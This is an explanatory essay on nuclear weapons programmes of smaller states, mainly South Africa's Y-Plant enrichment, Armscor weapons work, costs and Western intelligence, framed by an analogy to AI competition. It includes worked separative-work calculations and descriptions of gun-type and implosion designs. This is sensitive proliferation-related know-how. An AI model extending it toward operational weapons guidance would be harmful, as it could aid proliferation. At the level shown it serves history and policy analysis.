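# Nuclear weapons programmes of smaller states, and what they suggest about AI competition

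## What does it take to build a nuclear weapon, and why is AI compared with it?

Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. Ten states have built them since 1945, and nine still have them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearly estimate, puts the total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian. The tenth state, South Africa, built six weapons in secret, took them apart, and admitted to them only in March 1993 (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *South African Nuclear Program*, 2018).

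The first countries to build nuclear weapons wanted to keep them to themselves, and by 1968 they had a treaty to stop others from building them. South Africa, a mid-sized economy that grew more isolated every year, built them anyway. So did North Korea, one of the poorest and most heavily sanctioned countries in the world, which tested its first device in 2006. Some people infer from such cases that although the United States and China now lead in artificial intelligence, a determined smaller country could become a serious competitor, perhaps without anyone noticing in time. If they are right, an agreement between the two would leave out countries that matter.

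"Smaller state" needs a separate definition in each field. For nuclear weapons it means any state other than the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. For AI it means any state other than the United States and China. Russia, Britain and France are therefore great powers under the nuclear definition but smaller states under the AI one.

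*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, affect the balance of power, and could do harm on a global scale. Most focus on the great powers and the institutions they set up or proposed, such as the Manhattan Project, the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and the Cold War arms treaties. One of the works comes close to the argument about smaller states. In it, Toby Ord (2022) reasoned from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even under wartime security, and that rival teams would stay close behind. But the Soviet Union was a superpower with the industry to use what its spies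 learned. How useful a leaked idea is to a country without that industry depends on what else it needs to build a bomb.

### Fission and the material it needs

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Each of these can split another nucleus, which can lead to a chain reaction. In a small lump of material, most neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain amount, called the critical mass, enough neutrons hit other nuclei to sustain the reaction, and in a weapon it grows until the heat blows the material apart. Material that can sustain a chain reaction is called fissile. In practice, the fissile material in weapons is either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235 (U-235). Isotopes are versions of one element that differ only in the weight of their atoms.

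Neither uranium-235 nor plutonium-239 occurs naturally in a form usable in weapons. Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent U-235, and the other 99.3 per cent is U-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium*, 2021). A state can enrich the uranium, which means raising the share of U-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2026) classes uranium as highly enriched (HEU) from 20 per cent upwards, and weapons usually use about 90 per cent. Alternatively, a state can put uranium into a reactor, where some of the U-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. It must then separate the plutonium chemically from the used fuel, which is called reprocessing.

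Enriching uranium is difficult because U-235 and U-238 are the same element, so ordinary chemistry can barely separate them, and their atoms differ in weight by little more than one per cent. A single machine achieves very little, so an enrichment plant passes the uranium through a long chain of machines, called a cascade. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so chemists can separate them with known methods, but used fuel is dangerously radioactive and the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. The plutonium route also needs a reactor, which gives off heat when it runs.

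Obtaining the fissile material is the hardest part of building a bomb. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, contrast this with the last stage, making the weapon itself, which can be done in small laboratories where outsiders can barely observe it. Enrichment and reprocessing leave detectable emissions or need large, visible plants. Governments and inspectors have therefore watched the production of fissile material for decades, because it holds back states that want a bomb and gives early warning of their efforts.

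A nuclear weapon takes a small amount of fissile material by industrial standards. The IAEA uses a threshold called a "significant quantity". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the definition as the approximate amount from which one "cannot exclude" that somebody could make an explosive device, allowing for losses in the process. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For HEU it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of U-235, according to a table on file at the American nuclear regulator, the NRC. These are accounting thresholds for inspectors, not instructions for building a weapon. The IAEA monitors thousands of tonnes of civilian material and has to notice when a few kilograms go missing.

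### How to measure the work of enrichment

The separative work unit (SWU) is, in the words of Eurostat's *Glossary: Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021), "the standard measure of the effort required to separate isotopes of uranium". It looks odd at first, because it measures effort in kilograms. The formula explains why. An enrichment plant takes in a feed of uranium and puts out two streams: a product with more U-235 than the feed, and a waste stream, the tails, with less. Call the masses of feed, product and tails F, P and W, and the share of U-235 in each stream x. No uranium disappears inside the plant, and no U-235 either, which gives two balances:

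$$F = P + W \qquad\qquad F x_F = P x_P + W x_W$$

MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for a course on nuclear economics, then defines the separative work S. With its repeated term written as V, the formula is:

$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

V assigns a value to each kilogram of uranium based on how far its two isotopes have been separated. The value is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either isotope. The separative work, S, is the total value of the material leaving the plant minus the value of what went in. Since V is a pure number, S is measured in kilograms. S matters for budgets because, according to the handout, in an ideal plant it is proportional to the total flow of material through the machines, and so to the energy and equipment required.

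In a plant that leaves 0.2 per cent U-235 in the tails, making one kilogram of reactor fuel at 3 per cent U-235 takes 5.5 kilograms of natural uranium feed and a little over 4 separative work units (SWU). One kilogram at 90 per cent, in the same plant, takes about 176 kilograms of feed and 227 SWU. A state with plenty of ore can reduce the work by using more feed. If it leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails, the kilogram at 90 per cent takes about 193 SWU and 218 kilograms of feed.

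About three quarters of the 227 units needed to reach 90 per cent go into reaching 3 per cent, the level used in ordinary reactor fuel. Natural uranium holds some 140 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235, and at 3 per cent only 32 are left. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already removed most of the U-238 that a bomb-maker needs to remove. This gives a state that enriches uranium for power stations much of a weapons capability, whatever its intentions.

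In the MIT handout, enriching uranium for 20 tonnes of 3 per cent fuel costs 8.8 million dollars, at an illustrative 100 dollars per SWU. One significant quantity at 90 per cent takes about 6,300 SWU, roughly a fourteenth as much work, and would cost some 630,000 dollars at the same rate. But no supplier sells enrichment for bombs, so a state that wants HEU has to pay for the plant, the years of learning to run it, and often secrecy, which together make up nearly all of the cost.

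### Two kinds of weapon

A state with enough fissile material still has to bring it together quickly. A gun-type weapon fires one piece of HEU into another, so that two pieces too small to sustain a chain reaction become one that is large enough. The principle is simple enough that builders can trust it without a full test, and the United States dropped such a bomb on Hiroshima without having tested one. However, each weapon requires a large amount of HEU. Plutonium does not work in a gun-type weapon because it gives off too many stray neutrons, which would start the reaction before the pieces had fully come together.

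An implosion weapon uses conventional explosives to compress a core from all sides. Compression pushes the nuclei closer together, so the weapon needs less material, and the method works with plutonium as well as HEU. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was an implosion weapon. The design is much harder to engineer because the compression has to be even, and states that choose it have usually wanted to test it.

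The choice of material therefore largely determines how visible a programme will be. A gun-type weapon made with enriched uranium requires no reactor, reprocessing or test explosion, while a plutonium weapon requires a reactor and reprocessing and is hard to build without a test. South Africa used uranium, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that the South African design, like the Hiroshima bomb, needed no full-scale test. North Korea began with plutonium. South Africa's programme stayed largely hidden and North Korea's did not, and some of that difference is due to physics rather than to either government's skill at concealment.

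### The treaty and its gaps

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which five states had done. Under Article I, these states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state make them. Every other member promises under Article II not to make or acquire them, and under Article III to accept safeguards, in which the IAEA uses accounting and inspections to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. In return, Article IV affirms the right of all members to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

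Article IV has large consequences because of the arithmetic of enrichment. The treaty does not forbid a member to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, but it requires the member to declare the material and let inspectors account for it. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, reprocesses its used fuel openly.

In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites. But accounting for all the declared material does not show whether a state has an undeclared plant. Allison and Herzog recount that in 1991 outsiders discovered an extensive secret programme in Iraq that safeguards had largely missed. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. States choose whether to sign it, and 144 had one in force by the middle of 2025 (IAEA,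 2025).

Even with the protocol, reaching certainty takes time. In a statement to the IAEA's board on the safeguards results for 2025, the EU (2026) noted that for 75 states the agency had reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. The evaluation was still under way for another 63 states with the protocol in force. The agency could confirm that the material these states had declared was in peaceful use, but not yet that they had declared everything, which is not in itself a reason to suspect them.

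A second gap is that the treaty binds only states that join it. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and the IAEA inspects only particular items and facilities there, under separate agreements. A member can also withdraw under Article X, on three months' notice, if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests in danger. Members of Iran's parliament were debating such an exit in November 2026, Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Membership does not guarantee access for inspectors either. According to the same EU statement, the IAEA could no longer verify the highly enriched uranium Iran had earlier declared.

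Allison and Herzog borrow three terms from the political scientist Vipin Narang for how states pursue nuclear weapons. A state that hedges develops the technology under a lawful civilian programme and puts off the decision to make a weapon. A state that hides works in secret and hopes to finish its arsenal before others find out. A state that sprints builds the bomb as fast as it can and accepts that others will see. Governments move between these strategies as the risk of exposure changes.

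### Who has built them

| State | First test | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 1949 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Britain | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state; joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state; joined in 1992 |
| Israel | None acknowledged; probably had weapons by about 1967 | Never joined |
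| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| South Africa | None acknowledged; first usable weapon in the early 1980s, all since dismantled | Joined in 1991 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985; announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

Five great powers built nuclear weapons in the nineteen years after 1945. Five smaller states followed over the next four decades, and no others have done so since 2006. South Africa and North Korea succeeded, but this slow pace and the failures of other states are reasons to doubt that determination is enough. The right-hand column also suggests that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had some effect. No smaller state has tested a weapon while a member in good standing. India and Pakistan had never joined, and North Korea announced that it was leaving more than three years before its first test.

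### The comparison with AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Building one requires large numbers of specialised chips, which supply the computing power, or compute, to train and run it. Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run it. Several of the works that Hatz reviews compare chips to fissile material, because both are physical goods that a state must obtain and that few suppliers can provide. The same literature acknowledges that the comparison is limited, since chips are not radioactive and are harder to detect, and the release of a model's weights has no nuclear counterpart. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium, whereas someone who steals weights has the finished model. Whether the nuclear cases tell us anything about smaller states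 in AI depends on three questions: whether such a state could afford a frontier model, as even North Korea could afford the bomb; whether it could hide the work, as South Africa did; and whether it could gain much by arriving late. A bomb of 1945 design would still deter an enemy today, but a model is no longer at the frontier once others have built more capable ones.

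## How did South Africa build its weapons?

South Africa had been in the nuclear industry for more than twenty years before its government approved a nuclear explosive in 1974, and it owed its start to the United States and Britain. In 1945, while the Americans were looking for uranium for the Manhattan Project, the South African Chamber of Mines found it in nearly all of the country's gold mines. American and South African engineers worked out together how to extract it, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian 1995), and in 1950 the United States and Britain agreed to buy it for their weapons programmes. South Africa eventually sold them more than 40,000 tons of uranium concentrate, by the Nuclear Museum's count.

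South Africa's trading partners also trained its scientists and engineers. *South Africa's nuclear weapons programme* (Enger, 2008), a report for Norway's defence research institute, describes how young South Africans studied nuclear physics and engineering in the United States, Britain, Germany and France, many of whom came home to work in the nuclear programme. Under a 1957 agreement, the United States sold South Africa a research reactor, Safari-1, which started up in 1965 at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, where the state's Atomic Energy Board (AEB) had its research centre. Over the next ten years the Americans supplied about 100 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium fuel for it. Safari-1 was under safeguards and its used fuel went to Britain for reprocessing, so South Africa gained experience from the reactor but no bomb material. A. J. Roux, who founded the nuclear programme, said in 1976 that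 its progress was due "in large measure to the training and assistance so willingly provided" by the Americans.

The AEB first tried both routes to fissile material, producing plutonium and enriching uranium. It built a small second reactor, Pelinduna, as a step towards a power reactor that would produce plutonium, again using American uranium and heavy water. Pelinduna started up in 1967, but the AEB dropped the project two years later because it was taking money from enrichment.

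### The Y-Plant

Enrichment research began in secret in the 1960s, in a small warehouse in central Pretoria. According to David Albright's 1994 history of the programme for the Institute for Science and International Security, the first laboratory success came in 1967 and the decision to build a pilot plant in 1969. By then too many people knew about the project for the government to deny it. Prime Minister John Vorster announced it to parliament in July 1970 as a commercial venture, and the government set up the Uranium Enrichment Corporation to build the plant at Valindaba, next to Pelindaba.

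The commercial purpose was believable, since South Africa exported uranium and could charge more for it enriched. But Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who examined the weapon designs for the IAEA in 1993, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that a nuclear explosive was a secondary goal of the corporation from the beginning. South Africa had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept inspectors out of the pilot plant, known as the Y-Plant, for as long as it made weapons material.

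The Y-Plant used an aerodynamic process. Operators mixed uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium, with hydrogen and forced the mixture at high speed into small tubes, where it spun. The tubes stood still, unlike the rotors of a centrifuge. The spinning pushed the slightly heavier molecules, which contain U-238, outwards, and the plant drew off the lighter part separately. The gas went through a long cascade of these tubes. The process used a lot of electricity, and the hydrogen was a hazard.

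Construction began in 1971 and the first stages ran in 1974, but the whole cascade did not operate until March 1977. The plant produced its first small quantity of HEU in January 1978. In August 1979 the uranium compound reacted with the hydrogen and left solid uranium inside the equipment, and the plant made no more HEU until July 1981.

The formula for separative work shows what such a plant could produce. The waste from the Y-Plant still contained 0.456 per cent U-235 on average, according to Cochran (1993), in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*. For one kilogram of product at 90 per cent, the two balances give the feed and the waste in kilograms:

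$$F = \frac{0.9 - 0.00456}{0.00711 - 0.00456} \approx 351.2 \qquad\qquad W = F - 1 \approx 350.2$$

The values per kilogram, V, are 1.758 for the product, 5.337 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the separative work is:

$$S \approx 1.758 + (350.2 \times 5.337) - (351.2 \times 4.869) \approx 161 \text{ SWU}$$

Albright assumes the plant averaged 10,000 SWU a year, which would yield about 62 kilograms of HEU a year. Albright's own figure is about 60 kilograms, enough for roughly one weapon, since each South African weapon held an estimated 55 kilograms.

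For each kilogram of enriched uranium, the Y-Plant used twice as much natural uranium as a plant that leaves only 0.2 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, but did almost 30 per cent less enrichment work. This trade-off suited South Africa, whose gold mines produced uranium as a by-product. A country without its own ore might not be able to make the same choice.

In practice the Y-Plant produced less than this. ISIS estimates that it made about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched above 80 per cent over its lifetime, enough for seven weapons. Cochran counts between eight and nine years of HEU production, excluding the breakdown and the months when the plant made power-station fuel, which gives an average of about 46 kilograms a year. Chemical losses and unwanted mixing of the gas reduced output, and some of the enrichment work went into fuel for Safari-1.

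Cochran's own figure was much higher. He estimated from the quantity of waste that South Africa still had 731 kilograms of HEU in 1993, enough for twelve weapons. But the plant would have had to average 13,000 to 14,000 SWU a year on HEU alone to make that much. Its engineers originally designed it for 10,000 to 15,000, and Albright reports that it never reached its design output. The lower estimate fits the plant's record of faults better. South Africa declared the actual amount to the IAEA but did not publish it.

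Either way, the plant that enriched the uranium for South Africa's whole nuclear arsenal was small. The country later built another, with about 30 times the capacity (300,000 SWU a year), to fuel its two nuclear power reactors at Koeberg, near Cape Town.

### From mining explosives to bombs

In the 1960s the United States was promoting nuclear explosions for civil engineering through its Plowshare programme. South Africa had a large mining industry, and in 1971 its minister of mines approved research into "peaceful nuclear explosives". At first only three engineers worked on it. In 1972 a small team from the Atomic Energy Board (AEB) moved to Somchem, an explosives and propellant factory near Cape Town, to work on a gun-type device. The team tested a scale model without nuclear material in May 1974. That year the AEB reported that a nuclear explosive was feasible, and Prime Minister Vorster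 approved its development and an underground test site in the Kalahari desert.

Whether Vorster was approving a weapon is still in dispute. The chronology *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) lists the competing dates for the start of a weapons programme. A 1983 American intelligence report gave 1973. President F. W. de Klerk, who ended the programme, and IAEA officials gave 1974. Waldo Stumpf, who later ran the AEB's successor, the Atomic Energy Corporation, gave 1977, and officials of the state arms company Armscor gave 1978.

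Some of the disagreement over dates is about labels, because the early research for a mining explosive and for a bomb is much the same. Kelley accepts that South Africa could have justified a mining explosive at the time, but thinks senior AEB officials probably had military ambitions from early on. He also notes that the first design was large even for mining. The later dates come from the organisations that did the work, and Stumpf's date makes the AEB's first years civilian. De Klerk had less reason to give a late date. In his speech of 24 March 1993, printed in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Proliferation Issues* (1993), he said that the government decided on a "limited nuclear deterrent capability" as early as 1974.

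In a 1995 lecture, Stumpf partly blamed the programme on South Africa's isolation (Stumpf, 1995). Portugal withdrew from Angola and Mozambique, Cuban troops arrived in Angola from 1975, and other countries restricted arms sales because of apartheid. The United States also stopped supplying fuel for Safari-1, although South Africa had already paid for some of it. Stumpf thought this helped push South Africa towards the bomb and ended what little influence the Americans had. The dates support only part of his argument. The government announced the enrichment plant in 1970 and approved the explosive in 1974, before the fuel shipments ended in 1975. Isolation may explain why South Africa kept going and turned to deliverable weapons, but the project was already under way.

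Work on the device went faster than work on the uranium. The Somchem team tested a full-scale model with natural uranium in 1976. By the middle of 1977 the AEB had a complete device except for its HEU, which the Y-Plant had not yet produced. The AEB was preparing to rehearse a test in the Kalahari when the Soviet Union discovered the site by satellite, and the government abandoned it under foreign pressure. In 1978 the AEB built a second, smaller device, and in November 1979 it fitted this device with the first HEU from the Y-Plant, enriched to about 80 per cent. South Africa could now explode a nuclear device underground, but no aircraft could deliver it.

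### Armscor and the missing years

The discovery in the Kalahari embarrassed the government, which decided that scientists could not keep a military secret. P. W. Botha, the defence minister, became prime minister in September 1978 and appointed a committee to plan the programme. In July 1979 the committee recommended building seven weapons and moving the work from the AEB to Armscor. The AEB, which merged with the enrichment corporation in 1982 to form the Atomic Energy Corporation, continued to supply the HEU and some of the physics.

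Armscor opened a new building for the work, Circle, in May 1981. Its staff were mostly mechanical and aerospace engineers who, in Kelley's judgement, understood reliability, manufacturing and security but not physics. They had a low opinion of the AEB's device because, by their standards, nobody could be sure that it would explode when intended or that it would not explode by accident. They finished their own first device, a prototype, in April 1982 according to Armscor, or in December according to Stumpf.

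Stumpf writes that further devices then "followed at an orderly pace of less than one per year", matching the enrichment plant's output. Several histories give a similar account, with a new device about every eighteen months. Kelley disagrees, writing that a trial with a dummy weapon in about 1982 revealed a serious safety defect in the mechanical design. By his account, Armscor then completed no devices until 1988, and finished most of the usable weapons in 1988 and 1989. He complains that other histories have covered up or ignored this gap.

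Earlier work supports Kelley's version, although the dates differ by a year. Albright wrote in 1994 that Armscor's first safety mechanism did not work adequately, that redesign and requalification took several years, and that the first fully approved weapon was ready in August 1987. Enger also puts five years between the prototype and the next bomb. Some of Kelley's account rests on his own memory, because the IAEA lost most of its detailed records of the 1993 visits. The official pace reasonably describes how fast the Y-Plant produced uranium, but not how fast Armscor produced bombs.

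| Date | Device | What South Africa could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | First full-size device, by the AEB | Rehearse a test; it had no HEU |
| 1978, with HEU from November 1979 | Second AEB device | Explode it underground |
| 1982 | Armscor's first device | Use it as a prototype |
| 1987 to 1989 | Four approved weapons, by Armscor | Drop them from a modified Buccaneer bomber |
| Unfinished in 1989 | Seventh device of the planned arsenal | Nothing yet; Armscor had made the core and some parts |

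South Africa is usually said to have completed six weapons: the AEB's second device, the prototype and the four approved weapons. Kelley counts five of these as weapons, presumably the prototype and the four approved ones.

The delay came while South Africa was fighting in Angola, and the war was going badly. Kelley concludes that nuclear weapons cannot have been vital to the war effort, since the government waited six years for a mechanical repair. The delay also shows that fissile material, though the hardest thing to obtain, was not the only obstacle. South Africa had chosen the simplest kind of nuclear weapon and built a device by 1979, but it needed another eight or nine years to make one it considered safe to load onto an aircraft.

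### People and money

Armscor's programme employed about 100 people in the early 1980s. About 40 of them worked directly on the weapons, including 20 who built them. The others were mostly in administration and security. By 1989 the staff had grown to 300, about half of them in weapons work. At a workshop in Zimbabwe in April 1993, South African officials spoke of about 400 people at any one time and 1,000 over the life of the programme, according to a record by the Programme for Promoting Nuclear Non-Proliferation (PPNN, 1993). These numbers are probably higher because they include people outside Armscor.

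Armscor's share of the work was cheap. According to ISIS, its yearly operating budget rose from about 10 million rand ($2.9 million at the 1994 exchange rate) in the early 1980s to 20 to 25 million rand ($5.9 million to $7.4 million) by the end of the programme. The new Advena laboratories and improvements to Circle cost another 36 million rand, or about $10 million. Even if Armscor had spent 25 million rand in each of nine years, its running costs and these building works would total only about 260 million rand, excluding the original construction of Circle.

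The programme as a whole cost far more. Stumpf put the total at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The officials in Zimbabwe said 700 to 800 million rand, and the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs* reported $250 million. None of these totals separated enrichment from weapons. But if Armscor spent around 260 million rand at most, about 60 per cent of even the lowest total went elsewhere, and the Y-Plant was by far the largest other expense. Stumpf's ten-year total may also leave out some of the cost of building the plant in the 1970s.

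The dollar figures make the programme look cheaper than it was, because they were converted after the rand had lost most of its value. A conversion in the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, equates a million dollars in the 1970s with 800,000 rand. That makes a rand worth about $1.25, against 29 cents in 1995, so what South Africa spent in the 1970s was worth about four times as many dollars as the later conversions suggest. The totals also leave out the uranium mines, foreign degrees and research reactor that South Africa already had, so a country starting without them could not have bought the same programme for $200 million.

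### What the weapons were for

In April 1978 the government adopted a strategy with three phases. In the first, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. In the second, if an enemy such as the Soviet-backed Cuban forces in Angola threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States or other powers what it had. In the third, if they still did not intervene, it would announce its weapons or explode one underground. The government never went beyond the first phase.

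The threat was thus directed at friends as much as at enemies. South Africa hoped that Western governments would rescue it rather than see a nuclear weapon used in Africa. Albright called the weapons "the last card in a political bluff", though nobody knows whether the bluff would have worked.

De Klerk said South Africa never intended to use the weapons, and every official Albright interviewed told him the same. The African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, did not believe this. Roger Jardine, who coordinated the ANC's science policy, described apartheid South Africa as a "high-tech laager guaranteed by nuclear weapons" (a laager is a defensive ring of wagons). Many ANC members thought the government would have dropped the bombs on black Africans to preserve white rule.

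Armscor spent most of the 1980s making the weapons deliverable. Yet on the evening of de Klerk's speech, Stumpf told a television interviewer that South Africa could have used the devices only in an underground test. When the interviewer asked about aircraft and missiles, he agreed that in theory either could have carried them. Armscor officials later explained to Albright that a Western government might not take the threat seriously if South Africa could show it only a test device. That argument makes sense within the strategy, but acting on it also gave South Africa bombs it could use in a war. *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes a threat to use them on the battlefield as a last resort. According to Enger, the armed forces had a list of targets for conventional weapons that would have served for nuclear ones too.

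Some evidence also supports the government's account. Kelley found few military requirements in the programme's documents, and the armed forces seemed reluctant to take part. They did not specify how powerful the explosion should be, which they would have needed to know to plan an attack. A handful of bombs would have been of little use against troops spread over open country, and using one would have made South Africa a pariah. The government therefore probably had no detailed plan for nuclear war. This evidence does not show what a government facing defeat would have done, and the ANC could not check, because officials destroyed the last policy documents on the day of de Klerk's speech.

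### How much help came from abroad

De Klerk also told parliament that South Africa had never acquired nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country or cooperated with one. "What we did, we did on our own," said the foreign minister, Pik Botha. Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* reported that the ANC called this claim "laughable" and named the United States, France, West Germany and Israel as helpers.

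American help went to the civilian programme, as did the French power reactors at Koeberg, which were under safeguards. The Becker nozzle, a West German enrichment process, works on similar principles to the Y-Plant, and the South Africans certainly knew about it from published research. But their separating elements were different, and both participants and Western government experts told Albright that the plant succeeded mainly through years of trial and error in South Africa. Albright concluded that claims of dependence on the German process were exaggerated.

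South Africa bought many parts and materials abroad. It obtained valves and instruments for the Y-Plant by roundabout routes, and small quantities of uranium hexafluoride from France without safeguards. For the weapons programme it imported machine tools and furnaces. Most of these were not under nuclear export controls, but buying them broke the sanctions against apartheid. When South Africa could not buy something, its engineers had to find their own solution, as they eventually did for the seals on the Y-Plant's compressors. Albright judged that the country depended less on imports than Iraq or Pakistan did.

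Israel's role is the hardest to determine. The two countries had a long, secret military relationship. A Johannesburg newspaper reported in 1993 that from 1977 South Africa exchanged 50 tonnes of uranium concentrate for 30 grams of Israeli tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that can boost a nuclear explosion. Officials admitted buying tritium but would not name the seller. The Mail & Guardian reported on a court case in which a former go-between in the nuclear programme described receiving a million-dollar gift from the Israelis.

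These dealings make it hard to accept de Klerk's denial in full, but they do not show that Israel helped to build the bombs. South Africa's weapons contained no tritium, and its research on boosted weapons remained theoretical. Albright judged significant Israeli help with the design unlikely on the available evidence, and the gun-type weapon was simple enough for Armscor to design without it. The IAEA's visits in 1993 could not settle the question because, according to Kelley, South Africa had made it a condition that inspectors would not investigate foreign suppliers. The answers could have exposed people and companies to prosecution for breaking sanctions, he explains.

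## How much of South Africa's programme stayed hidden?

American analysts noticed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, though people often cite it as one that nobody noticed. By the middle of 1978 they knew where the country enriched its uranium, had photographed its test site, and had identified a laboratory where they thought its scientists were designing a bomb. They had no clear idea how far the work had got, and as far as the public record shows, they never found Circle, the building where Armscor made the weapons.

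It helps to separate four questions, because outsiders did much better on some than on others.

| Question | What outsiders knew by 1989 |
|---|---|
| Did South Africa have a weapons programme? | US intelligence was almost certain by 1978 that the government wanted the option of a bomb; in the 1980s most specialists assumed that a programme existed |
| Where did the work take place? | The Y-Plant from 1970, the Kalahari test site from 1977, a weapons laboratory at Pelindaba by 1978; apparently never Circle |
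| How far had it got? | Fairly good estimates up to 1980, then little direct evidence |
| How many weapons were there? | Guesses of "several" |

Most of the evidence is American. *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) collects more than thirty declassified documents, many from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), although censors blacked out large parts of some. The Soviet Union may have known more, because Dieter Gerhardt, the commander of the Simonstown naval base near Cape Town, spied for it until his arrest in 1982.

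### A new way to enrich uranium

When Vorster announced the enrichment plant in 1970, he did not explain how it would work, and the CIA spent the next five years trying to find out. At first its analysts knew little more than what the AEB's chairman had claimed, that the process was cheap to build but used a lot of power. In June 1973 they were still deciding between a jet nozzle and various forms of diffusion. They got a better lead in February 1974, after an American company's representative had talked to executives at Africa's largest supplier of industrial gases, and it pointed to an aerodynamic process. By March 1975 the analysts thought the process resembled the West German Becker nozzle, and two months later South Africa disclosed enough to confirm that they were broadly right.

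Even then, the CIA was inconsistent. In August 1978 a CIA reviewer attacked *The Nuclear Axis* and listed the book's account of the enrichment process among its falsehoods. Richelson points out that the CIA had believed much the same thing three years earlier.

To judge the risk of a bomb, it was more important to know how far the plant could enrich uranium than what method it used. In November 1976 CIA analysts studied photographs that South Africa had published and concluded that the plant might enrich beyond 20 per cent, the threshold for highly enriched uranium (HEU), though they did not foresee any need for it to do so.

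The analysts were also sceptical about weapons. When the AEB's vice-president said in July 1974 that South Africa was able to make them, the CIA replied in its weekly bulletin that the country could not yet do so, which was correct. In September 1976 the agency considered a remark by another AEB official that the country would have to make an atom bomb. It found no convincing evidence of such work and suspected that South Africans made such remarks for foreign audiences. This time the agency was wrong, as that same year the AEB's team tested a full-scale model of its device at Somchem and drillers were working on the test shafts in the Kalahari. The secret was well kept inside South Africa too. An Armscor official told Albright he doubted that Somchem's own managers knew what the team was doing.

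### The Kalahari test site

The AEB had chosen Vastrap, a testing range in the Kalahari desert, and drillers sank two deep shafts there between October 1975 and November 1976, according to Kelley. No foreign government appears to have recognised the site until mid-1977. On 6 August a Soviet representative delivered a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to President Jimmy Carter, saying that a Soviet satellite had detected what looked like preparations for a nuclear test. Two days later Brezhnev wrote to the British prime minister, James Callaghan, asking him to put pressure on South Africa.

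According to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*, the Americans seem to have already had similar images of the site but told Britain nothing until after Brezhnev's letter. If so, they probably hadn't understood what the images showed. Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013), a collection of declassified intelligence reports, includes a draft of Carter's reply, dated 10 August, which asked the Soviet Union for the site's coordinates, size and layout. By 12 August American satellites were photographing the site.

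Gerhardt gave Albright a different account of who knew first. He said a Russian had told him that the Soviet Union showed the United States evidence of the programme in 1976 and raised options including a military strike on the Y-Plant, which the Americans supposedly rejected. This account is second-hand, and Brezhnev's message reads more like a first report of the programme.

Western governments spent the second half of August pressing South Africa not to test. France's foreign minister warned of "grave consequences" for relations with South Africa, implying that France might cancel the power reactors it had agreed to build at Koeberg. An American official told the Washington Post that the US government was 99 per cent certain South Africa was preparing for an atomic test. J. W. de Villiers, who is widely believed to have led the AEB's explosives work at the time, later said he ordered the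 site to shut down as soon as others exposed it. In Kelley's account, the site closed in September, after a small aeroplane, possibly the American ambassador's, flew over. The test party got its orders the next evening, took the site apart overnight and buried much of the equipment in case foreigners came to inspect.

Those governments were right about the site's purpose but wrong about what was about to happen there. The AEB had no HEU and was planning a rehearsal with a dummy core. American analysts soon worked out part of this. In September the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reported that South Africa had a "high caliber" programme but found no evidence that the country had produced or acquired fissile material. The Y-Plant made its first HEU the following January.

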